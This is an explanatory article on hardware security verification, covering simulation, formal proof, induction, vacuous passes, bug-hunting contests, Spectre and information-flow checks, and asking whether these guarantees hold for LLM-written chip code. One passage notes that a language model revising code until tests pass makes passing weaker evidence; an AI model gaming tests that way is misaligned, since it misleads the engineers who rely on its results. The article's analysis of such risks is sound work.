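# Hardware security verification and whether its guarantees carry over to LLM-generated code

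## How chip designs are checked before manufacture

Hardware verification is the process of checking, before a chip is made, whether its design does what the designers intended. Security verification is the part that deals with an adversary who controls the chip's inputs, or some of its software, and wants to read or change what they should not. Engineers use two families of methods for both. In simulation, they run the design on many inputs and look for wrong behaviour. In formal checking, they use a program to prove that a stated kind of wrong behaviour cannot occur. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write some of the designs, tests and proofs. How far the guarantees of these methods carry over to LLM-generated code depends on what the methods guaranteed in the first place.

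### From specification to silicon

A chip begins as a specification, a document that sets out what the chip should do and how it connects to its surroundings. Engineers turn the specification into RTL (register-transfer level), which describes the chip as registers, which store bits, and logic that computes their new contents on every tick of the clock. RTL is text, usually in the languages Verilog or SystemVerilog, and looks much like a computer program. Software then converts it into a network of logic gates and lays out the gates and wires, and the layout goes to the factory. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) puts verification at 60 to 70 percent of the cost and schedule of developing a chip.

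Engineers can fix an error in RTL by editing the code, but fixing the same error in silicon requires another round of manufacture. Few projects avoid an extra round. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Logic errors remain a major cause of the extra rounds, and respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing and security. The survey does not establish why the figure fell.

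Once a chip is in a customer's machine, the remedy for a flaw depends on where the flaw is. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published advisories on more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026. Some of these were in software, which a vendor can patch. *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026) describes flaws that cut the time for guessing a six-digit disk-encryption PIN from 19 years to 20 days. The AMD machines probably need only new firmware, but those with Winbond-based flash memory need new hardware. GhostWrite, a defect in a processor from the Alibaba subsidiary T-Head, lets any unprivileged program read and write physical memory. According to *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024), the only mitigation is to switch off the processor's vector extension, which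 also disables core functions.

### When a bug is a security flaw

A functional bug makes a chip misbehave for an ordinary user. TechSpot's *Intel confirms Hyper-Threading flaw affecting three CPU generations* (2026) describes one in some Intel cores that run two streams of instructions at once, where one stream can delay the other more than it should. To call something a security flaw, an engineer has to name an asset, such as an encryption key or the settings that control access to memory, and specify the attacker's capabilities. The engineer also has to state whether the asset must stay secret (confidentiality), unaltered (integrity) or usable (availability).

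A hardware module can work as designed and still be insecure. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined the module through which configuration requests enter NVIDIA's open-source Deep Learning Accelerator. Each request is a 50-bit packet with an address, data and two control bits, but no field for the sender's privileges. In simulation, tests written by a language model sent 31 requests. Thirty reached the units they were addressed to, and the other went to an address with no unit behind it. Forwarding requests is the module's job, so none of this is a functional bug. It becomes a vulnerability if untrusted software can reach the module in a finished chip. That can't be determined from the module's RTL alone, and the paper limits its claim accordingly. Checking a single module typically leaves such questions open, because chipmakers assemble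 designs from several vendors' blocks, a practice that *A Survey on SoC Security Verification Methods at the Pre-silicon Stage* (Kibria, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor, 2024) lists among the main sources of risk.

A design can pass a full functional proof and still leak data. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) examines the arithmetic part of an Intel core, which Intel was already verifying formally. The specifications of some operations leave part of the result undefined, because no one uses that part and leaving it undefined saves power. In the paper's simplified example, an 8-bit operation shares a 16-bit result bus, and the circuit leaves the upper half switched off. The upper eight bits still hold data from the previous 16-bit operation, and the 8-bit operation puts them on the bus. Functional checks don't catch this because the specification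 accepts any value there. Of about 2,000 operations, 10.6 percent had some undefined result and 2.2 percent failed the leak analysis. Tracing those failures revealed several real, previously unknown leaks, which Intel dealt with before the product shipped.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel turned towards formal methods because of an accidental flaw in its new Pentium processor, which users learned in 1994 sometimes divided wrongly. The processor computes a quotient one base-4 digit at a time, using the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder to look up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries. Five entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. When a division used one of them, the processor subtracted nothing instead of twice the divisor, and the later digits could not correct the error. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005) puts the rate at one error in 9 billion random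 divisions. In the most notable case, 4195835 divided by 3145727, the answer is off by about one part in 16,000. Intel spent $475 million replacing the chips.

Pratt's lesson for testers is that a plan to test every reachable part of a design omits any part that everyone wrongly believes is unreachable, so the mistake goes undetected. Error rates for random inputs are also a poor guide when the inputs are not random. In divisions of small whole numbers from which Pratt had subtracted one millionth, a relative error of at least one in a million turned up once every 400 divisions. These rates are least useful for predicting errors under attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs.

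The cause of the Pentium division bug is disputed. Intel blamed a script that dropped five entries from a lookup table when copying it to the chip. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the table on the silicon under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, which he traced to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. If Shirriff is right, the chip matched its intended table, so only a check against division itself would have caught the bug. Bar Kama and Kaivola trace Intel's focus on formal verification of arithmetic to this bug. Such verification became routine in the company's processor projects in 1999.

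### Sampling runs, or covering all of them

Engineers check chip designs mainly by simulation. A simulator is a program that imitates the RTL cycle by cycle, while other code, called a testbench, supplies inputs and checks the outputs. This method can test only a sample of the possible inputs. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) point out in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*, an account of work on Intel's Core i7, that a single instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs of inputs. At one pair per cycle, a real Core i7 at its launch speed of 2.66 GHz would need about 10³¹ years to try them all. The full-chip simulation ran at 2 or 3 cycles per second, and all the simulation before manufacture, on a large server farm, equaled no more than a few minutes of running time on one actual processor. Engineers therefore choose their samples carefully and measure what the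 samples exercised, an approach called coverage-driven testing.

A formal tool mathematically analyzes all possible runs of the RTL at once. For instance, it can replace an input bit with a symbol *a* and carry it through the gates as algebra. If the tool finishes, it produces either a proof or a run that goes wrong. It may not finish, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of stored bits. Engineers then check a smaller block or settle for a bounded proof, which covers only a fixed number of clock cycles from the starting state. Any proof applies only to a model of the circuit, and Kaivola and colleagues note that the finished circuit can behave differently from its logical description because nobody can model every electrical effect beforehand.

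Take a chip with a lock bit that protects its start-up settings. The *specification* states what the design should do, perhaps only in part: "Software can lock the start-up settings, and nothing may change them until the next reset." A *property* is one precise, checkable statement, such as "once the lock bit is 1, it stays 1 until reset". An *assertion* is a property in code:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) lock |=> lock);`

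In words, except during reset, if the lock is 1 at one clock tick, it must be 1 at the next. An *assumption* is a restriction on the inputs or surroundings that the tool accepts without proof, such as the factory test pin staying at 0. A *counterexample* is a concrete run that breaks the property. For example, software sets the lock, the chip sleeps and wakes, and the lock reads 0.

Simulation also needs an *oracle*, a way to tell that a run went wrong. The assertion above can serve as one. The researchers who found GhostWrite ran the same instructions on five processors and investigated whenever one result differed from the rest. Another kind of oracle is a *reference model*, a second implementation whose results count as correct. For the Core i7's arithmetic, Intel's testers used a simulator of the processor's internal instructions.

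The lock assertion covers only half of its specification. A design could pass the assertion by holding the lock at 1 and still let a stray write change the settings.

### Five questions about a passed check

Two checks can both be called proofs but provide very different levels of assurance. The answers to five questions show the difference. The Core i7 project illustrates them well because Kaivola and colleagues reported their conditions with unusual care. Their team dropped coverage-driven testing for the execution cluster, the part of the core that carries out computations, and relied mainly on proof.

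| Question | Answer for the Core i7 execution cluster |
|---|---|
| What artifact did the team check? | The RTL of the cluster, which implements over 2,700 internal instructions. Memory and the finished silicon lay outside the proofs. |
| Against which property? | For each instruction, the result agrees with a formal specification that engineers wrote. |
| Under which assumptions? | Conditions on signals from neighbouring parts of the chip. The team also ran these as checkers in full-chip simulation, and refined many of them as a result. |
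| Up to what bound or test budget? | No bound on cycles. The proofs rest on about 800 conditions that hold from start-up onwards. The effort was about twenty person-years. |
| Trusting which tools? | Intel's Forte verification software, and the compiler that turns RTL into the model Forte works on. |

The third row is easy to overlook. If an assumption is too strict, the proof excludes the runs an attacker would look for, but the tool still reports success.

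### What language models now write

Zheng and colleagues survey language models that produce RTL, assertions, testbenches, repairs for buggy designs and material for formal proofs. Outside hardware, models write ordinary programs, sometimes with proofs that a computer can check. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) cites a study of 202 design tasks in which 83 to 88 percent of the Verilog passed simulation. Only 3 to 10 percent of the versions in a C-like hardware language passed, largely because their interfaces did not fit the standard testbenches.

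Industry has adopted the tools quickly but unevenly. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, which draws on the same 2026 survey as Siemens, reports that 82.8 percent of 604 participants use AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent call it broadly integrated. The most common uses are debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the share that uses language models must be lower, by an unknown amount.

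### Soundness and adequacy

Formal proof should remain sound when a language model writes the design, because the tool works on the text of the design and nothing in its calculation depends on the author. It is less clear that the guarantees of testing carry over. Kaivola and colleagues describe the hope behind coverage-driven testing, which is that engineers who test every interesting situation they can think of will also test most of those they did not think of. That hope rests on long experience with the mistakes of human designers, and a language model may make its mistakes in different places. If the model can also revise its code until the tests pass, passing them is weaker evidence that the code works on inputs they left out.

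A design can also pass its checks and still be wrong, which was a problem long before language models. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, wrote of the 2018 industry survey that changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications were a common theme among engineers. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* says that even when coverage is complete and every formal property passes, a product can still fail when its parts interact under real conditions.

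Three bugs in the Core i7's execution cluster reached silicon, the fewest for any cluster in the design, and full-chip testing caught two more that formal verification had missed. Two of the five were in logic that the team had not yet verified, and the other three came from a wrong formal specification, so none came from the tool proving something false. In one of those three, the RTL and the specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and lacked a change that the designers had intended, so they matched even though both were wrong. The same thing would happen if a language model misread the requirements and wrote both a design and its assertions from that misreading. Kaivola and colleagues thought that a mechanical comparison of the formal specifications with the testers' reference model would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors. Such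 a comparison can catch an error only if the reference model does not share it.

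## A lock register: proving one security property

A block of about fifteen lines of RTL is enough to illustrate the formal proof of one security property. The block holds a secret key in a register. Software writes the key at start-up and then sets a lock bit, after which nothing should change the key until the next reset. By mistake, locking also starts a 16-bit counter, perhaps left over from a debugging aid, and the lock clears when the counter reaches 65,535.

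```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) begin
    lock <= 0;  count <= 0;  key <= 0;
  end else begin
    if (write_key && !lock) key <= key_in;
    if (!lock) begin
      lock  <= set_lock;
      count <= 0;
    end else begin
      count <= count + 1;
      if (count == 65535) lock <= 0;
    end
  end
```

The `<=` operator gives a register its new value at the clock tick. An attacker who can run software on this chip only has to wait for the lock to open, which takes about two thirds of a millisecond at 100 million cycles per second, and then write their own key.

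The property to prove is the lock assertion introduced earlier:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) lock |=> lock);`

The part before `|=>` is the assertion's trigger.

### From code to formula

A formal tool first turns the block into a transition system with a formula I describing the initial states, a formula T linking each state to its possible successors, and a formula P that is true in every state that satisfies the property. The assertion compares two consecutive ticks, so the tool adds a register, `prev`, to store the previous value of the lock. A state s then consists of the lock, the counter and `prev`, 18 bits in all. A prime marks the value after the tick.

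```
I(s):      lock = 0,  count = 0,  prev = 0

T(s, s'):  prev' = lock, and
           if lock = 0:                    lock' = set_lock,  count' = 0
           if lock = 1 and count < 65535:  lock' = 1,         count' = count + 1
           if lock = 1 and count = 65535:  lock' = 0,         count' = 0

P(s):      not (prev = 1 and lock = 0)
```

Reset does not appear in T because the assertion is disabled during reset and I describes the state just after reset. The key does not appear either, because nothing that determines the lock's value depends on it. The tool drops the key, which makes the problem smaller.

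### A hundred clean cycles

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a fixed number of cycles. The tool makes one copy of the state for each tick, links the copies with T, and requires that P fail somewhere along the way. For 100 cycles the formula is:

```
I(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ T(s1,s2) ∧ … ∧ T(s99,s100)
      ∧ (¬P(s0) ∨ ¬P(s1) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(s100))
```

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Every variable in the formula is a bit, so this is a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, where the task is to find bit values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. Any solution is a counterexample because it describes a run from the initial state to a violation.

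The solver finds no solution for the lock register, so the tool correctly reports a bounded proof of 100 cycles. In the fastest attack, software sets the lock in the first cycle, the counter takes another 65,535 cycles to reach its limit, and the lock clears at step 65,537. The tool therefore finds the attack only with a bound of at least 65,537 cycles.

An engineer who reads "proven to depth 100" has to know how deep the design's behaviour goes, which the tool does not report. *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* (Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, calls limited coverage the method's main weakness and notes that industry often uses the method to find bugs. It suits that job because it can handle designs with tens or even hundreds of thousands of inputs, outputs and state variables.

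### Induction

A different argument removes the bound. Suppose P holds in the initial states, and suppose no step of the design leads from a state where P holds to one where it fails. Then P holds for ever. The first condition is the base case and the second is the induction step. To check the step, the tool gives the solver this formula and hopes that it has no solution:

`P(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ ¬P(s1)`

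The formula does not contain I, so the solver may start from any combination of the 18 bits that satisfies P, whether or not the block can reach it. On the lock register, the solver immediately finds a solution in which the lock is 1 and the counter is 65,535, and one cycle later the lock is 0. The engineer then has to decide whether the starting state can occur. It can, because the counter rises by one per cycle while the lock is 1, so the bug is real.

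The counter's width hardly affects this check. With a 32-bit counter, the chip would open its lock after 43 seconds. A full-chip simulation at the Core i7 project's two or three cycles per second would take about half a century to reach that point, but the induction step would still fail on a single pair of states.

When a one-step argument is too weak, the tool can use a longer run-up. In k-induction the base case covers the first k states, by bounded model checking, and the step requires P to hold in k consecutive states before the one where it might fail:

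`P(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ P(s1) ∧ … ∧ P(s(k−1)) ∧ T(s(k−1),sk) ∧ ¬P(sk)`

A larger k rules out more of the impossible starting states, because the design must first pass through k good states in a row.

### When the alarm is false

Now change one line of the block so that the counter returns to 0 after 999:

`count <= (count == 999) ? 0 : count + 1;`

The line that clears the lock is still in the code, but the counter never gets near 65,535, so the lock is never cleared. The property is true, yet the induction step still fails with the same counterexample as before, in which the lock is 1 and the counter is 65,535. This time the failure is a false alarm because the design can't reach that state.

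Raising k helps only slowly. With k = 2 the solver starts at 65,534, with k = 3 at 65,533, and so on down to 1,000, which no state leads to. The induction step first succeeds at k = 64,537. It is much easier to give the tool a fact about the counter. "Count is at most 999" is an invariant, meaning it is true in every reachable state. One-step induction proves it, because the counter starts at 0 and from any value up to 999 the next value is also at most 999. With the invariant added, the solver can no longer start at 65,535, and the proof of the lock property succeeds with k = 1.

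Kunz and colleagues describe the same false alarms in interval property checking, a Siemens method that also starts from arbitrary states, and they count the search for invariants as extra manual work. In the industrial case studies they cite, an engineer using such methods to cover a design's entire behaviour verified about 2,000 lines of RTL a month. But on Infineon's TriCore, an automotive processor with more than 130,000 lines of Verilog, the tool proved almost all properties within a few minutes each.

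IC3, an algorithm Aaron Bradley published in 2011, finds invariants itself. Many tools list it as PDR (property-directed reachability). It keeps a series of sets of states, F0, F1, F2 and so on. F0 holds the initial states. Each later set Fi contains every state the design can reach within i cycles, and usually many that it cannot. IC3 picks a state in the newest set from which one step breaks P, such as the lock at 1 with the counter at 65,535. It then uses a SAT query to check whether any state in the previous set leads there. If none does, IC3 removes the picked state from its set. If one does, IC3 repeats the query for that predecessor, and a chain of predecessors that reaches back to an initial state is a real counterexample.

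Striking out states one at a time would take too long, so IC3 generalises. It deletes parts of the state's description, such as the values of some counter bits, as long as the query still has no solution, and then strikes out every state that fits what is left. It also copies each fact it has proved to later sets where the fact still holds. When two neighbouring sets are equal, no step leads out of them. They contain every reachable state and none that violates P, which completes the proof.

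In the changed block, every locked state with a count of 1,000 or more keeps counting to 65,535, so IC3 has to exclude all of these states. It cannot exclude counts from 0 to 999, because the block reaches them. It must therefore arrive at the engineer's bound, which it expresses as conditions on individual bits. The top six bits of the counter are 0, and the next five are never all 1 when either of the two bits below them is 1.

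Language models can propose invariants too. A wrong proposal only wastes time, provided the tool has to prove it before using it. But if someone enters it as an assumption, the tool uses it without proof and can then report a false property as proven.

### What the solver costs

All of these methods end in SAT queries, and nobody can promise how long a given query will take. Textbooks used to add that the worst cases must take exponential time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture, was right. Under this hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem, needs about 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that refutes the hypothesis. Its running time is roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), and that exponent grows more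 slowly than any fixed fraction of n (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, also with a machine-checked proof.

This changes nothing yet for hardware verification. Using OpenAI's parameters, Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm simply tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The formula that exposes the lock bug by bounded model checking has about 1.2 million state variables, a little over 2^20.

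The solvers in use instead guess values until they reach a contradiction, then learn from it a new clause that prevents the same mistake. *An Exponential Separation Between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) cites results showing that, whether or not P equals NP, such solvers with certain fixed rules for choosing the next guess cannot always find a short proof when one exists. Solvers succeed on many industrial formulas because those formulas have structure to exploit. An engineer finds out whether a particular formula is easy by running the solver on it.

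### Passes that mislead

Return to the faulty block, whose lock opens at 65,535. Suppose an engineer knows that start-up takes fewer than 50,000 cycles and wants to confine the tool to that phase:

`assume property (@(posedge clk) count < 50000);`

The tool now discards every run in which the counter reaches 50,000. From any remaining locked state, the next state is also locked, so the induction step succeeds and the tool reports a proof for any number of cycles. The chip is still as vulnerable as before, because the assumption describes how legitimate software behaves during start-up, and the attacker waits until start-up is over.

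A second kind of empty pass comes from this line, which an engineer might have written for some other check on the unlocked block and forgotten to remove:

`assume property (@(posedge clk) !set_lock);`

With this in force, software never sets the lock, so the assertion's trigger never occurs and the assertion passes without checking anything. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. The assertion would also pass on a block with no working lock.

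A cover statement checks for vacuity. The line `cover property (@(posedge clk) lock);` makes the tool search for a run in which the lock is 1. If no such run exists, something is wrong with the design or the assumptions. Commercial tools typically run this check automatically on the trigger of every assertion.

The vacuity check doesn't catch the 50,000-cycle assumption, because the lock does become 1 under that assumption. Checking whether each line of the RTL can ever execute might catch it, because the tool would list the line that clears the lock as unreachable. But the tool would also list that line in the harmless version of the block, where the counter returns to 0 after 999. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer can remove the assumptions and run the reachability check again. The line then becomes reachable only in the faulty block.

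### What a set of properties covers

The *cone of influence* of an assertion is the logic that can affect its truth. For the lock assertion it contains the lock, the counter and the input that sets the lock, but not the key. The other half of the specification therefore needs its own property, that the key keeps its value while the lock is 1:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) lock |=> $stable(key));`

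This assertion also passes on the faulty block, because the key does not change until the lock opens. Only the two assertions together express what the designers meant. Neither covers software reading the key, and some leaks can be detected only by properties that compare two runs of the chip.

A *proof core* is the part of the cone of influence that the proof used. When the counter returns to 0 after 999, the core includes the counter's update logic, because the invariant depends on it. Under the 50,000-cycle assumption, the update logic is not in the core, because the assumption supplies the only fact about the counter that the proof needs. An engineer who notices that the update logic is missing has a reason to question the assumption.

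Mutation analysis is another way to measure a set of properties. As Kunz and colleagues describe it, a tool injects faults into the RTL and counts how many make some property fail. If the `!lock` condition on writing the key is removed, the second assertion fails, as it should. If 65,535 is changed to 60,000 under the 50,000-cycle assumption, everything still passes, which again points to the assumption. Some undetected faults are harmless, though. In the version that stops at 999, changing the clearing value from 65,535 to 60,000 has no effect. The most demanding methods that Kunz and colleagues report require the properties to determine the design's behaviour completely, so that any two designs that satisfy them are equivalent. Even a complete set can share an error with the design, as happened on the Core i7, so the same study tells engineers to write properties without reference to the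 implementation.

Grajo, Lakshmanan and Nordstrom describe checking a security subsystem at the chipmaker Analog Devices in *Effective Methodologies to Accelerate Security Verification*. One requirement was that lock bits must not change after start-up, and all 132 properties for it passed. The assertions for the whole project reached 75.9 percent of the code in the block that sets privilege levels, 49.4 percent in the block that grants access, and 12.1 percent at the top level. The team accepted these figures because the assertions had reached the logic it considered relevant to security, so the result depends partly on that judgement.

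The formal tools also found two problems elsewhere in the subsystem, which had already been through functional verification. A register accepted settings outside its valid range, and a non-secure processor interface could read key information. One of the thousands of properties remained undetermined because the tool could not finish checking it.

### Tools and experts on buggy chips

To measure how often these methods find bugs, researchers have planted bugs in a chip design. *HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019) examined 31 security bugs in PULPissimo, an open-source system-on-chip with a RISC-V processor. The researchers and their co-authors at Intel had inserted 21, mostly modelled on published vulnerabilities, and the other ten were already in the design. They ran two studies on these bugs. In one, engineers used two commercial formal tools from the JasperGold family, one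 that checks assertions and one that looks for forbidden flows of data. The other was the first HACK@DAC contest, held in 2018 with 54 teams, 7 from industry. Contestants could use any method. According to *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, they all ended up relying on simulation and reading the code, which take less expertise under time pressure.

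| | At least one team found it | No team found it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tools found it | 8 | 7 |
| Formal tools missed it | 11 | 5 |

The formal tools found 15 bugs and the teams found 19. We can't rank the methods by these totals because the conditions differed. The engineers using the formal tools knew what and where each bug was, and wrote their properties accordingly. The teams knew neither, and the final round on PULPissimo lasted eight hours. Engineers doing real verification don't know the bugs in advance either, so 15 of 31 is closer to an upper limit for those tools than to the number they would be expected to find.

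Two of the seven bugs that only the formal tools found concern a lock register like the one above. In one, software could write to the register that locks the chip's general-purpose pins. In the other, a reset cleared that register. The lock assertion in this section would not have caught the second bug, because the assertion is off during reset and its specification allows a reset to open the lock, but PULPissimo's testers counted this as a vulnerability. In another of the seven, a debug unit compared only 31 of its password's 32 bits.

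Most of the misses happened because the engineers had not written a property for the tools to prove. According to the 2018 version, they managed to write properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs, although they knew about all 31. The tools did best on overlapping address ranges, where engineers can copy a number from the documentation into the assertion. They found half of the bugs that let a program gain privileges or shut down a service, and none of those that leaked secrets or misused cryptography. One bug put an encryption key in unprotected memory. The firmware chooses the key's address when the chip starts, so the RTL alone does not determine whether the address is protected, and the engineers could not write an assertion for it. No team found this bug either.

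Size was another obstacle. To check one address range on the chip's interconnect, the engineers needed 43 modules, and they struggled to load them all. The usual remedy is to leave some modules out of the model, but Dessouky and colleagues warn that the check may then find no bug only because the bug is in a missing module. The tools could not check some other properties at all. In a second open-source processor, Ariane, the researchers found that a forbidden memory access and an access to unmapped memory fail after different numbers of cycles, which lets a program learn how memory is laid out. The tools of the time tracked where data went but did not model how long it took.

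The teams and the formal tools missed different bugs. In one planted bug, an access check used `PULP_SEC`, a constant that is always 1, instead of `PULP_SECURE`. The formal tools missed the effects, but Dessouky and colleagues report that most teams spotted the substitution easily. The teams missed a fault in the memory bus that could let an access through after an earlier one had failed. The researchers built an attack on this fault in which one program floods the bus with invalid accesses while a second writes to protected memory and takes over the machine. The formal tool found the fault only after considerable effort by engineers who already knew where to look.

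HACK@DAC has continued, with sister events at other conferences. Its newer designs are buggy versions of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* describes what Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) found as contestants in 2024 and 2025. Their simulations showed that debugging stayed enabled in a chip's production state and that an encryption unit did not wipe its keys. A formal check of data flows found a path by which software could read parts of an encryption key. Assertions exposed a similar path in HMAC, the block that computes keyed checksums, and a signal that wiped HMAC's secrets when it should not have. Lint, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also flagged that signal.

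One of their bugs, in a block for cryptographic hashing, resembles the lock register's. Someone had inserted a counter that held back an error signal until the count passed a threshold. An ordinary simulation test caught it. That counter causes its fault at the start of a run, which short tests cover, whereas the lock register works correctly for 65,536 cycles and then fails.

The contest paper lists only representative findings, so it gives no detection rate to compare with the 15 of 31. It does record a change in how people write properties. Paria and colleagues had the language model draft an assertion for each suspected bug and then checked the draft with conventional tools, because a generated assertion can be valid code and still express the wrong property. *LASA* (2025) reports that model-written assertions detected five bugs in the 2024 OpenTitan design. One of these assertions requires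 any read from the HMAC key's addresses to return zero. *ATLAS* (2026) applies generated properties to the contest designs of 2018, 2019 and 2021. Lists of the bugs in the older designs have circulated for years, and a language model may have been trained on them, so its success on those designs is weaker evidence that it can find bugs in a chip nobody has examined.

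## A processor that must not leak secrets

A tool can check the lock assertion one run at a time, because any run in which the lock opens early violates it. Secrecy is harder to state, because a single run may not show a leak. For example, a multiplier might normally take eight clock cycles but finish after one if an operand is zero. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes this shortcut as common. If one operand is secret, anyone who can time the multiplier learns whether that operand is zero. A multiplier that always takes one cycle, or always takes eight, reveals nothing through its timing. Each multiplication on the leaky design looks just like one on a safe design, so a check that judges runs singly and accepts both safe designs must accept the leaky one too.

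The leak shows only when we compare two runs. *Non-interference*, which Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner (2020), in *Hardware Information Flow Tracking*, trace to Goguen and Meseguer, requires that a change in the secret inputs never changes what an observer sees. For any two runs r1 and r2:

`public_inputs(r1) = public_inputs(r2)  ⇒  observations(r1) = observations(r2)`

The secrets do not appear in the formula, so they may differ freely. The same formula can express integrity if untrusted inputs replace the secrets and protected data replaces the observations.

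### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that works on processors that compute every instruction correctly. It exploits guessing. When a processor reaches a branch and does not yet have the data to decide it, it predicts the outcome and carries on, and if the prediction was wrong it discards the results. Suppose a victim program contains this line, where `i` comes from the attacker:

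`if (i < length) y = table[64 * data[i]];`

The attacker first supplies many valid values of `i`, so that the processor predicts that the check will pass. Then the attacker supplies an `i` so large that `data[i]` lies outside the array, at the address of a secret byte. While the processor waits for `length` to arrive from memory, it reads the secret byte and uses it to pick an entry of `table`, which it copies into the cache, a small fast memory. When the check fails, the processor discards `y`. The registers now hold what they would have held without the prediction, but the entry is still in the cache. The attacker times a read of each entry of `table`, and the position of the fastest one reveals the byte.

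A comparison with a reference model doesn't catch this leak, because the final registers and memory are correct. But if we run the program twice with different secret bytes, the two runs leave different entries in the cache, and the attacker's later reads take different times.

### Two copies of one multiplier

Formal tools check properties of single runs. *Self-composition* gets around this by putting two copies of the design side by side, so that one run of the combined circuit is a pair of runs of the original. Here is the multiplier for 8-bit operands, with `x` and `sum` 16 bits wide:

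```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) begin
    steps <= 0;  done <= 0;
  end else begin
    done <= (steps == 1);
    if (steps != 0) begin
      if (y[0]) sum <= sum + x;
      x <= x << 1;  y <= y >> 1;
      steps <= steps - 1;
    end else if (start) begin
      x <= a;  y <= b;  sum <= 0;
      steps <= (a == 0 || b == 0) ? 1 : 8;
    end
  end
```

Let `a` be public and `b` secret, and let the observer see only `done`. The engineer connects both copies to the same clock, reset, `start` and `a`, but gives each its own `b`, and writes an ordinary assertion:

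```
multiplier m1 (clk, reset, start, a, b1, done1);
multiplier m2 (clk, reset, start, a, b2, done2);
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) done1 == done2);
```

The solver finds a counterexample, such as a = 5, b1 = 0 and b2 = 3. After the start tick, `steps` is 1 in one copy and 8 in the other, and a tick later only `done1` is 1. Both copies compute the right product, so a functional proof would have passed. When `a` is zero, both copies finish early and at the same time, which is harmless because `a` is public. Programmers call code without secret-dependent timing "constant-time", but as Deutschmann and colleagues note, the time may vary as long as it depends only on public information.

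The engineer repairs the design by setting `steps` to 8 every time. One-step induction still fails, because the solver may begin in a state where `steps` is 1 in one copy and 5 in the other. No run reaches that state, and adding the invariant that `steps` is equal in both copies excludes it. The proof then succeeds with `x`, `y` and `sum` free to take any values, so the solver doesn't have to reason about the arithmetic, which is usually the hardest part of a multiplier for a formal tool.

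### Labels instead of copies

*Information-flow tracking* needs only one copy of the design. It labels the secret bits and updates the labels as the design computes. Under the most cautious rule, a gate's output is labelled if any of its inputs is. A more precise rule also takes the bits' values into account. For example, an AND gate with an unlabelled 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the secret is, so its output needs no label.

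If a formal tool proves that the label can never reach a public output, non-interference holds, but the label can also reach an output when non-interference holds. Suppose the designer of the multiplier keeps the shortcut to save power, but adds a second counter that holds the result back until eight cycles have passed. Both counters depend on the secret, so they are labeled, and so is `done`, which raises an alarm. The alarm is false, since `done1` and `done2` never differ in the two-copy check. The labels don't record that the two delays always add up to eight. For this reason, *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) calls self-composition the most precise way to check information flow.

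Tracking takes little enough computation to use in simulation on designs too large for a proof, though it then covers only the simulated runs. It is less certain to reduce the computation needed for formal proofs, and Deutschmann and colleagues warn that the extra label logic can be prohibitive on a commercial-sized processor.

Researchers used tracking in simulation on OpenTitan, the open-source security chip from the contests. IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025) summarises the study, and two of the researchers, Rizzo and Oberg, describe it in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust*. Oberg works for Cycuity, which sells the tracking tool, Radix. The secret was a constant key, built into the circuit, that scrambles other keys in the chip's one-time programmable memory. The team's rule was that nobody should be able to read this key from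 the outputs of the memory's controller.

The key never reached those outputs unscrambled, but the tool found intermediate values of the key on the output of the scrambler, a block inside the controller. Although the team judged the risk low because the controller protects those values at its own boundary, OpenTitan changed the design. According to UC San Diego's *Putting a Name to a Face*, the public catalogue of hardware weaknesses first gained an entry for this kind of mistake in April 2025, based on the finding.

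The rule also requires someone to decide which information flows are acceptable. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) states the rule more strictly, allowing no knowledge about the key to leave the controller. But scrambled data depends on the key, so a strict non-interference check would reject any working cipher whose output is public.

### Unique program execution checking

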